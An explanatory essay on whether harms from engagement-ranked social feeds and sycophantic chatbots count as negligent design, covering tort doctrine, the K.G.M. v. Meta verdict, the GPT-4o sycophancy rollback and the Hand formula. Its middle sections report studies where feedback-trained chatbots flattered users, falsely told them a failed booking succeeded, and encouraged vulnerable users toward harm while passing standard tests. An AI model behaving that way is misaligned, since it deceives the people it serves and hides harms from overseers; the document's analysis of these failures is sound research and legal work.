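# Are harms from engagement-optimised and skewed-data AI systems negligence in design?

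## What does it mean to call an AI harm negligent?

Negligence is the branch of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that deals with carelessness. People are negligent when they fail to take the care a reasonable person would take against a foreseeable risk, and so harm someone to whom they owed that care. In the 2020s American plaintiffs began to bring negligence claims over recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees on a platform such as Instagram, and over chatbots such as ChatGPT. Models that score people for jobs or medical care also raise the question of negligence. The companies behind these systems rarely set out to hurt anyone, but that alone may not make a harm negligent. Whether it is negligent depends largely on what the designers wanted, what they knew and what they should have known, which differ from case to case.

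A 20-year-old woman, identified in court papers as K.G.M., alleged that she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube after using them since childhood. She blamed infinite scrolling, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations, according to the R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*. Meta and Google wanted her attention because it helped them sell advertising, but that doesn't mean they wanted to harm her. The parties disputed what the companies knew about the danger to children, and a Los Angeles jury had to decide what they should have known.

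The second case is a chatbot that affirms a delusion. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The plaintiffs allege that the chatbot reinforced delusional beliefs and endorsed suicidal thinking (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). They blame its "sycophantic design". Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. OpenAI presumably wanted a product that people found helpful and came back to. The plaintiffs say it rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing, so much of their complaint concerns what the company would have learned from that testing.

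Suppose a hospital buys a model to identify patients who need extra nursing care. The developer trained it on past medical spending because spending is easier to measure than need. One group of patients has long received less treatment for the same illnesses, so the model scores them as healthier than they are. This developer wanted accurate scores and may not have known about the gap, but could have found it in an afternoon by comparing scores with actual health for each group.

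### What the designers chose

The people in these cases chose an objective, a proxy and training data, and left the rest to computation. The objective is the quantity that training or ranking tries to increase. Nobody can directly measure what is good for a user, so they used a proxy, which is a measurable substitute. The training data are the examples from which a model learns patterns. A feed uses viewing time as a proxy for what people value. A chatbot uses users' ratings as a proxy for good answers, though people may rate flattery highly. The hospital system uses spending as a proxy for illness, and its data carry the old inequality in treatment into the new scores.

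Nobody wrote an instruction to agree with delusions. The National Law Review suggests that generative AI products may fit poorly into the usual analysis of defective design, and quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on how little developers can say about why a system picks one word over another. This is a real obstacle for a plaintiff who has to identify a faulty line of code. It is a smaller one if the "design" consists of the objective, the data, the tests and the safeguards, because people chose all of those and could have chosen differently. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, by the law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), applies the duty of care to such choices. For chatbots that defame people, it would require reasonable care in selecting training material, filtering, testing before release and updating afterwards.

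### The elements of negligence

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. K.G.M.'s case illustrates them best because a jury has already answered most of the questions they raise.

Duty means that the defendant owed the plaintiff care. An essay published by Lawfare describes a general duty to avoid harming the person or property of anyone whom a company's activities foreseeably put at risk, with narrower duties for emotional and reputational injury. The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025), omits duty because the judge will already have ruled on it. Some AI claims may fail on this element. The general duty covers the bodily harm suffered by a patient who misses treatment, but a job applicant whom a hiring model marks down loses wages, and courts have always been much more reluctant to find a duty of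 care where the loss is purely financial.

Under the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2024), designers breach their duty of care if they use less care than a reasonably careful designer would use in similar circumstances. Jurors weigh what the defendant "knew or should have known" about the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), dated 25 March 2026, jurors found that Meta had been negligent in the design or operation of Instagram.

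As the AEI article *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling* explains, the judge told the jurors that they could not hold a company liable for allowing third-party content on its platform or for recommending such content to K.G.M. They could consider features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The jury therefore found a breach in the features that kept the feed moving. It did not find that an engagement objective (a target built from clicks, comments, time spent, return visits or ratings) is a careless way to rank posts, and citing the verdict against recommendation algorithms in general overstates it.

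For causation, California jurors ask whether the negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Under the Judicial Council's *Civil Jury Instructions* (2026), a defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because another person, condition or event also contributed, but conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The jury found causation too. It awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation for the damage, as Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. The trial judge declined to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies were appealing by mid-July, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

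### The ladder of fault

Negligence is the lowest of the four levels of culpability that *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) takes from the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes. The other three, from highest to lowest, are purpose, knowledge and recklessness.

A person acts with purpose when they act in order to bring about a result. A company is unlikely to tune a feed in order to make children ill, but suppose it tunes the feed so that children find it hard to stop. If compulsive use is itself the injury, the company aimed at the injury. If the injury is instead the depression or lost sleep that compulsive use leads to, it was a side effect of what the company aimed at. Much of the argument over whether these harms are "intended" depends on which of those descriptions one accepts.

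Knowledge, the next level below purpose, means knowing that the result is substantially certain to follow. Tort law counts both purpose and knowledge as intent. Gervais and Nay cite *Garratt v. Dailey*, a 1955 Washington case about a five-year-old who moved a chair as a woman was about to sit on it. The boy could have acted with intent even without wishing to hurt her, if he knew that she would try to sit where the chair had been.

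Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. A feed designer who reads an internal warning about harm to teenagers and launches anyway may be reckless. The boundary is less firm than the definition suggests, and Rapp complains in *The Wreckage of Recklessness* that courts have never interpreted its key terms consistently.

A designer can be negligent without being aware of the danger. The hospital model's developer, who never compared scores across groups, could be negligent even if they acted in good faith. Ignorance excuses a designer only if it was reasonable. The Judicial Council treats the duty to test as part of what a designer "should have known", and quotes an older California decision under which a manufacturer is responsible for dangers that reasonable tests would have revealed.

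Strict liability is separate from the degrees of fault. It applies to harm without proof of carelessness or intent, so the designer's state of mind does not matter.

A company found negligent may have done something worse than act carelessly, because negligence is only the least that a plaintiff has to prove. The jurors in K.G.M.'s case ticked one box to say that Meta knew *or* should reasonably have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors, and nobody can tell from that answer which they believed. On a further form, the *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, the same jurors found by clear and convincing evidence that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud".

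Whether a harm is classed as negligent or intentional affects who pays and how much. In California, punitive damages require malice, oppression or fraud, so carelessness alone is not enough. An insurer that covers a company's negligence will usually refuse to pay for harm the company intended.

Plaintiffs have little reason to commit early to one account of a company's fault. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), by the law firm McGuireWoods, describes *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, in which the parents of a 23-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI deliberately aided or encouraged the death through ChatGPT's design. Based on the same conversations with ChatGPT, they also allege negligent design, negligent failure to warn, and strict liability for both the design and the lack of warnings.

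### Negligent design, design defect and failure to warn

A claim of negligent design concerns the designer's conduct, while a claim of design defect under strict liability concerns the product. A design defect is a flaw in a product's plan, shared by every unit made to that plan. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) and the decisions it quotes, a design is defective if either the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or the design's risks outweighed its benefits. Many courts outside California look instead for a reasonable alternative design, a feasible one that would have reduced the harm at acceptable cost.

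Scholars disagree about whether AI cases should focus on the product or on its developers' conduct. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, prefers to focus on the product, partly because developers' practices are often opaque. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, wants to return attention to the people who design, test and maintain the system. The hospital patient could use both approaches. She can show that the model underrated her without learning anything about the team that built it, but she would have to investigate the team to show that it skipped an obvious check.

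It is less clear how much the difference between negligence and strict liability matters in court. The Judicial Council's notes quote two California decisions. In one, the court said that negligence requires an "additional element", that the defect was due to the defendant's negligence. In the other, the court said that in design cases there is "no practical difference" and the claims merge. The second view is nearly right where jurors weigh a design's risks against its benefits, since the evidence for both claims is mostly the same. Even there, once a strict-liability plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design was not defective, whereas a negligence plaintiff carries the burden throughout. Under the consumer-expectation test, what scientists knew at the time is irrelevant. A chatbot company that reasonably failed to foresee sycophancy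 might therefore avoid liability for negligence but still have sold a defective product, if a court thinks ordinary people have settled expectations about how safe a chatbot should be.

A court would also have to consider a chatbot a product. According to the National Law Review, a Florida federal court treated Character.AI's chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features, but a California judge dismissed a negligent design claim, reasoning that Facebook is more like a service. In 2023, the judge in the coordinated California litigation that led to K.G.M.'s trial ruled that social media platforms were not products for this purpose, and let the negligence claims proceed without the strict-liability ones. Her jurors therefore had to consider a reasonable "platform designer or operator" instead of the manufacturer in the standard jury instruction.

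Under the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025), a plaintiff claiming negligent failure to warn must show that the defendant knew or should have known both that the product was dangerous and that users would not realise it, that the defendant gave no adequate warning, that a reasonable company would have given one, and that the omission was a substantial factor in the harm. Strict liability for failure to warn, set out in the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), covers risks known or knowable in light of generally accepted science, and a company's good reasons for not warning are no defence. The jury in K.G.M.'s case found against Meta on negligent failure to warn as well as on design. The two findings are separate because a warning does not excuse a careless design, and a notice that a feed may be habit-forming would do little to protect a nine-year-old.

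### The developer's intent and the system's apparent goals

Saying that an algorithm "wants" people to keep scrolling is harmless as shorthand, but in an argument about fault it confuses the developer's state of mind with a pattern in the software's behaviour.

Ayres and Balkin argue that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do. They worry that where liability depends on intent, a company could escape it by handing the task to a program. They would therefore judge the people who design and deploy the program by objective standards, chiefly reasonable care. They argue that the law sometimes requires proof of a guilty mind to avoid frightening people out of lawful speech and action, but a program has no liberty to protect. They also argue that no one should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with an artificial one.

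Gervais and Nay think this gives too much weight to the idea that intent is a mental state. Courts infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay therefore think a court could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and hold the humans behind it responsible. They support this with an experiment in which an AI agent had to build a small web server while the researchers removed software it needed and corrupted its configuration. In fifty trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. They point out that courts treat this kind of persistence as a sign of purpose.

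Perhaps so, but a person had supplied the goal that the system persisted towards. Applied to a feed, the argument shows at most that the system steadily pursues viewing time. A user's depression is not part of that objective, and steady pursuit of viewing time does not make it a goal. Gervais and Nay make a stronger argument when they say that a manufacturer's deliberate decision to induce reliance can replace proof that it meant harm, since that is at least a claim about people. Even then, someone has to show that the manufacturer knew, or should have known, that the reliance was dangerous.

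Defendants might also use the confusion to blame the AI system. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do.

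## How does optimising for engagement produce harm that nobody requested?

A company's claim that nobody could have foreseen its system's behaviour is a claim about how the system works. The central calculation in a social media feed is simple enough to do by hand.

### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens a feed, the software gathers a pool of posts and estimates how likely this user is to like each one, comment on it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts from the highest total to the lowest. A post's score is therefore

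score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction and each w is the weight for that reaction. Machine-learning models estimate the probabilities from records of what users did in the past. The company's staff choose the weights.

Suppose two posts compete for the top of a feed. The numbers are invented.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.12 | 0.05 |
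| Probability of a comment | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a share | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Score if all three weights are 1 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Score if the weights are 1, 15 and 5 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

With equal weights, post A scores slightly higher. If the company decides that a comment should count fifteen times as much as a like, and a share five times as much, post B scores 0.05 + 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.95 and ranks well above post A, though the user and the posts are the same. Post A could be a photograph of a friend's baby, and post B a claim that the other party's voters are traitors. Whoever raised the weight on comments may have wanted more conversation between friends, but the formula gives a furious comment the same weight as a kind one.

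In March 2023, Twitter published the weights its ranking formula gave to different kinds of engagement. No major platform had done so before, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who analysed the release for the Knight First Amendment Institute. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported that a reply had 27 times the weight of a retweet, and a like had half the weight of a retweet. A reply that drew a response from the tweet's author had 75 times the weight of a retweet. Narayanan noted that Twitter kept the weights outside the main code because it adjusted them so often, so they were among the easiest parts of the design to change. He also found a high weight on negative feedback such as "not interested in this tweet", which means the company can also use the formula to hold a post back.

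Replies are rarer than likes, so they need a larger weight to affect the total. A large weight on replies therefore does not prove that a company prefers quarrels. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of more recent code from X (formerly Twitter), makes this point against people who treat the weights as an exchange rate between likes and replies.

X released new ranking code on 20 January 2026, according to the trade site PPC Land. A model based on Grok, X's language model, now predicts users' reactions, but X still describes the final score as a weighted combination of these predictions. The model makes about sixty predictions, by JOPR's count, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at a post. In 2023, Narayanan praised Twitter for apparently leaving out such involuntary signals, because people pause over trashy posts that they would never choose to share.

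In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking weights to favour posts that were likely to start conversations among friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, presented the change as good for users and said he expected them to spend less time on the site. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported on leaked documents in which Facebook's own researchers had warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage. The episode is a clear example of a benign aim pursued through a bad proxy, though Facebook has revised its ranking many times since. When Twitter's weights became public, Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, remarked on how closely they resembled Facebook's.

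### What engagement ranking puts in front of people

A feed might be full of angry posts because its user follows angry people. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) set out to separate the effect of Twitter's ranking from the effect of whom users follow. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the ranking would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets shuffled together.

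The researchers measured differences in standard deviations of the answers about the chronological feed. Tweets that the ranking chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75. Readers also said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about their opponents, by 0.17.

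Engagement was an especially poor proxy for what Twitter users wanted when the tweets were political. The company's internal tests found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, which Twitter might cite as evidence that it was giving them what they wanted. But when Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these, the political tweets in the ranked feed scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. Across all tweets, users preferred the ranked ones very slightly (by 0.06 standard deviations), so an average over the whole feed would have hidden the result for political tweets.

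Asking users what they want would not have solved the whole problem. The researchers also built a feed from the tweets each user said they valued most, and it was less angry and less partisan. Most of that improvement came from dropping tweets by the user's opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same.

The participants in this study were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and they reported their feelings tweet by tweet. Testing whether hostile posts change people's attitudes over a longer period required altering real feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) altered them without X's cooperation in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 people installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feed. A language model checked each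 political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and labelled the post hostile if it expressed at least four. The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days, then spent a week moving hostile posts down the feed for one group and adding extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds kept their original order.

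Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their controls, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to roughly three years of the long-term change in American partisan feeling. Anger and sadness also moved in the expected directions during scrolling, but the researchers could not detect those effects afterwards. The final version of the paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in November 2025, reports the shift in warmth as two points. Beckwith points out in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the shift lasts.

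A larger experiment that directly tested whether ranking makes people more hostile did not confirm it, even though the two studies found that ranking promotes hostile posts and that such posts make people more hostile. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Neither switching the ranking on nor switching it off had a significant effect on hostility between the parties.

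Moving people from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased their use of X and made their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Moving people the other way had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues explain that the ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following them after the ranking was turned off. If they are right, a company cannot fully undo the effects of a ranking by withdrawing it.

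The two experiments on X are compatible. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile posts by about 91%, a much more targeted change than swapping one whole feed for another, and they did it during an election campaign. Together with the audit of Twitter, the experiments are good evidence that ranking for engagement changes what people see, and that what people see slightly changes some of their attitudes. But nobody could sue over a cooler feeling towards the other party. A claim like K.G.M.'s depends on effects on users' mental health, for which the evidence is different.

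### How users' ratings train a chatbot

Chatbot developers also combine weighted scores, but they use them to train a model rather than to sort posts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. It starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of "reward signals" scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals concern correctness or safety, and others concern whether users like the answer. OpenAI's staff decide how much each signal counts.

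A thumbs-up records how an answer struck the user at the time. Someone who shows a chatbot a bad business plan can see at once that the reply is encouraging, but may not find out for a year that it was wrong. Suppose users approve of 60% of answers that agree with them and 50% of answers that correct them. Each round of training then makes agreement a little more likely, because agreement gets more reward, even if the corrections were better answers.

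### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, shows how this can get past a large company's checks. The update combined several changes, including better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations and an additional reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. Like the new training signal, these tests relied on users' approval, so a model that had become better at winning approval was likely to pass them.

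Some expert testers thought that GPT-4o's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy; they were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and was researching emotional reliance, but its launch process didn't test for either. The company chose its favourable numbers over its testers' unease and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

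The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI found that the model was flattering people, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, it added that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not isolate how much the thumbs-up signal had contributed.

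These admissions include evidence both for and against finding OpenAI at fault. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so it is hard to argue that the company wanted the result. It also tested the update in several ways and withdrew it within days. Yet it knew of the risk, had no test for it at launch and overrode the only people who had noticed anything odd. Those facts are close to what a plaintiff needs to show that a company should have known. Lawsuits over GPT-4o raise further questions about what the company knew and when.

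### Experiments on training for approval

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) described the danger of training on thumbs-up ratings. The researchers took a small Meta model that had already had safety training and used other language models to play the users. These simulated users talked to the model and rated it, and the researchers retrained it on those ratings, then repeated the cycle.

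Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what had happened, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In a therapy scenario, some users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs, and the chatbot learned to give it.

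In the first experiments every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. The researchers then reduced the proportion of such users to 2%. The chatbot still learned to encourage them, and it recognised them from the background information that came with the conversation. It behaved properly with everyone else. The researchers chose the 2% figure themselves, so it is not an estimate of how many real users are vulnerable. But the result shows a serious limitation of A/B tests that report averages, because the average can look excellent when 98 users in 100 get good answers and the other two come to harm.

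Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by mixing ordinary safety data into the training, but this barely helped in the therapy scenario, even when that data made up as much as three quarters of the total. They then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying about tickets and began to talk users out of travelling. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a company that ran only those tests could have wrongly concluded that its model was safe.

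The experiment's obvious weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers concede that their simulated ratings do not represent most users, but argue that a small minority behaving this way is enough to produce the harm. Their models were also small compared with commercial chatbots, though the effect appeared in another family of models with up to 27 billion parameters. The experiment shows that this kind of training *can* produce targeted harm, but gives little evidence of how often it does so in products.

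The same problem can arise where a model competes for an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, each model wrote two versions, and twenty simulated readers chose between them. They then trained the model on the winning versions. A second method also trained it to predict the readers' comments. Another language model checked the results for deception and other harms.

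With the second method, Qwen's social media posts beat those of the untrained model in 57.5% of contests. The share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, although the researchers had told the model to stay truthful. One post reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the source article had reported at least 78. Llama also became more popular with the simulated readers, winning 52.4% of its contests, but its disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm that El and Zou examined, which suggests that it is a common but not inevitable side effect of this kind of training.

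The paper's best-known figures are easy to misread. Its abstract sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training runs. The election figures also come from different runs, and only the social media pair describes a single model. The rises are also relative increases from low starting points. When Llama learned from readers' comments, for instance, misrepresentation in its sales pitches went from 2.3% to 2.6%. The researchers checked one result with real people, who preferred that model's pitches to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but the test did not measure how many buyers the false ones would have misled.

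### What was foreseeable, and from when

What a company should have known depends on when it acted, so the dates of these findings matter as much as their content.

Facebook was the first platform on notice about feeds, because its own researchers had written the warnings. The rest of the industry could read about them from September 2021, so a platform that gave heavy weight to comments after 2021 could reasonably expect more anger in its feeds. From May 2023, when Milli and colleagues first posted their results, Twitter also had evidence that its ranking promoted hostile political tweets beyond what users' choice of accounts could explain.

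That is a narrower point than critics of social media often want to make. The studies concern political hostility among adults, so Meta would not have learned from them that a child might become unable to stop scrolling. K.G.M.'s lawyers could not have proved their case with them, because the general kind of harm that the plaintiff suffered has to be foreseeable.

For chatbots, the warnings came earlier in the product's life. Williams and colleagues cite research from 2022 and 2023 that found language models tend to confirm users' beliefs, and gave some evidence that training on human ratings contributes to this. By the end of 2023, a developer could foresee that rewarding approval might produce flattery. The more specific danger, that a model might single out a vulnerable minority and still pass the usual tests, was described in work published in November 2024.

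It seems fair for a small firm that licenses someone else's chatbot to argue that a careful company need not redesign its training because of a simulation with small models. That argument is weak for OpenAI, which was discussing sycophancy in this model before April 2025 and could have tested for it without accepting any of the simulation's conclusions. The competitive effects that El and Zou found, however, cannot count against a product launched before their paper appeared in October 2025.

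OpenAI's account of 2 May 2025 described the training signal, the misleading tests and the missing check in enough detail for any other developer to look for the same fault. A company that has since added users' ratings to its training without testing for sycophancy can hardly say that it could not have foreseen the result.

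## What would a reasonable designer have done?

A company that could foresee a harm is negligent only if a reasonable designer would have done something to prevent it. Designers can make almost any product safer by spending more money or removing features, so courts need a way to decide when a missing precaution amounts to carelessness.

### The Hand formula

The best-known method comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit appeal about the *Anna C*, a barge that sank in New York Harbor in January 1944. The barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before. While he was away, a tug's crew rearranged mooring lines, a row of barges drifted loose, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak.

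Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and left it with a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand never put numbers into his formula. He observed that the danger rises in a storm or a crowded harbour, and he counted the bargee's confinement as a burden as well as money, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison".

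For an app feature, P in the formula has to be the amount by which the precaution would reduce the risk. If the precaution is a limit on night-time viewing, P excludes the risk to teenagers who would become ill even with the limit.

Suppose a video platform has 10 million users under 18 and could switch off autoplay for them at night. The change would cost $40 million, including the inconvenience to users. It would remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of a $1 million injury for each minor, preventing 100 injuries and $100 million of loss. A company that left autoplay on would breach its duty. If the true effect is a tenth as large, the change would prevent 10 injuries and $10 million of loss, and a reasonable company could decide against it. The change breaks even if it prevents 40 injuries, which is a risk reduction of 1 in 250,000 for each minor.

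| Invented night-time limit | Cost (B) | Injuries avoided | Loss avoided (P × L) | Negligent to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million minors, original estimate | $40 million | 100 | $100 million | Yes |
| All 10 million minors, a tenth of the effect | $40 million | 10 | $10 million | No |
| Only the 1 million heaviest night-time users, a tenth of the effect | $4 million | 6 | $6 million | Yes |

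The last row assumes that costs fall in proportion to the number of users and that six of the ten avoidable injuries occur among the heaviest users. A company that was right to reject a limit for everyone may still have been careless to reject a narrower one. A plaintiff can choose which missing precaution to sue over.

Not knowing the size of the effect is a weaker excuse than it sounds. If the company thinks the two estimates for the full limit are equally likely, the expected saving is $55 million, which exceeds the cost. The limit is worth adopting if the higher estimate has more than a one in three chance of being right. A $1 million trial that would settle the question is also a precaution, and probably the first one a careful company would take.

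Lost advertising revenue is the most awkward item in B. A platform that shows fewer videos at night sells fewer advertisements, and its managers will see that as a cost. But advertisers may spend the money elsewhere, in which case society loses much less than the platform does. A jury that accepted the platform's full figure would be treating the money the platform makes from a habit as a reason to leave the habit alone.

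### Two tests for a defective design

Jurors make a similar comparison when they decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the risk-utility test, which California calls risk-benefit, they weigh the severity and likelihood of harm against the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer alternative, according to a law firm's guide, *CACI 1204 Risk-Benefit Test*. The California Supreme Court explained in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that the test lets a manufacturer show how complex its decisions were and what it would have had to give up. Where courts require a reasonable alternative design, the rule quoted in Selbst's *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) is that leaving it out must also make the product "not reasonably safe".

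For a feed, the alternative could be the same software with a lower weight on comments. Twitter's engineers adjusted such weights often, so a platform would find it hard to argue that changing them was impractical. Someone injured by a chatbot would struggle to train a safer one as evidence, but the company may already have done so. For example, OpenAI's alternative to the flattering GPT-4o was the version it restored a few days later.

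An alternative design can also have drawbacks that its supporters overlook. For example, the feed that Milli and her colleagues built from users' stated preferences showed people fewer opposing views, which a platform could reasonably count against it.

Under the consumer-expectations test, the judge first decides whether ordinary users can form reasonable minimum expectations about the product's safety in the circumstances. If they can, the manufacturer may not use expert evidence to argue that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, according to the Judicial Council of California's notes. The test can apply even to a complicated product. The standard is what a hypothetical reasonable consumer would expect, so a plaintiff's own surprise at being hurt is not enough.

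This test suits some chatbot failures better than most complaints about feeds. People do not need to understand machine learning to expect that a homework helper will not encourage a child to commit suicide. They have no similar expectation about how heavily a feed should weigh comments or how many videos it should play in a row, so a plaintiff who objects to those choices will probably have to show that a better design was available.

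### Which precautions work?

Changing a feed's ranking is feasible, since Piccardi and his colleagues did it without X's help. Their experiment provides little evidence of how many injuries the change would prevent, because they measured adults' political feelings, not children's health.

The benefit of a usage limit depends on whether it stops people from using the app. A reminder that a teenager can dismiss with one tap barely inconveniences users and may achieve almost nothing. A feed that stops at midnight restricts them more and should have a larger effect, though some teenagers will move to another app. A platform could measure the effect by applying the limit to a random group of users and asking users with and without it about their sleep and mood. Counting only minutes on its own app would miss the time users spend on other apps instead.

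Staged release means giving an update to a small group before everyone else. It catches common faults well if the company looks for them. Suppose an update seriously harms 1 user in 100,000. A trial with 10,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including a victim, and the company would need roughly 300,000 users for a 95% chance. Someone would also have to recognise the case. For rare harms, the main benefit of a slow release is that fewer people have the faulty version when the first reports arrive.

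Testing a chatbot for sycophancy before release prevents harm only if the developer can correct what the tests reveal. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that developers can. In the study, AI agents tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, mostly in small open models, including sycophancy in the narrow sense of giving in to a user's stated belief. For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them, with about half an hour of training per attempt. The agents could not copy a stronger model's answers or train on the test questions, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

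Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score it closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Each method's score was the geometric mean of its results on several tests, so a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero. For all ten problems, the agents' top method beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements also persisted in larger models and in most simulated conversations. When the agents optimised for a single test, however, the results did not generalise, so a developer that relies on one sycophancy benchmark may have reduced sycophancy less than it thinks.

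The agents only partly reduced sycophancy. In two comparisons, the complete system closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap, and each figure comes from a single run. A jury would have to use the amount by which such training reduces the probability of harm (P), which is much smaller than P itself.

The burden is small by comparison. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for the full 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, excluding computing hardware, staff and the tests. Nearly all the agents' methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique from 2023. A developer in early 2025 could therefore have tried the same basic approach, although it could not have known these results.

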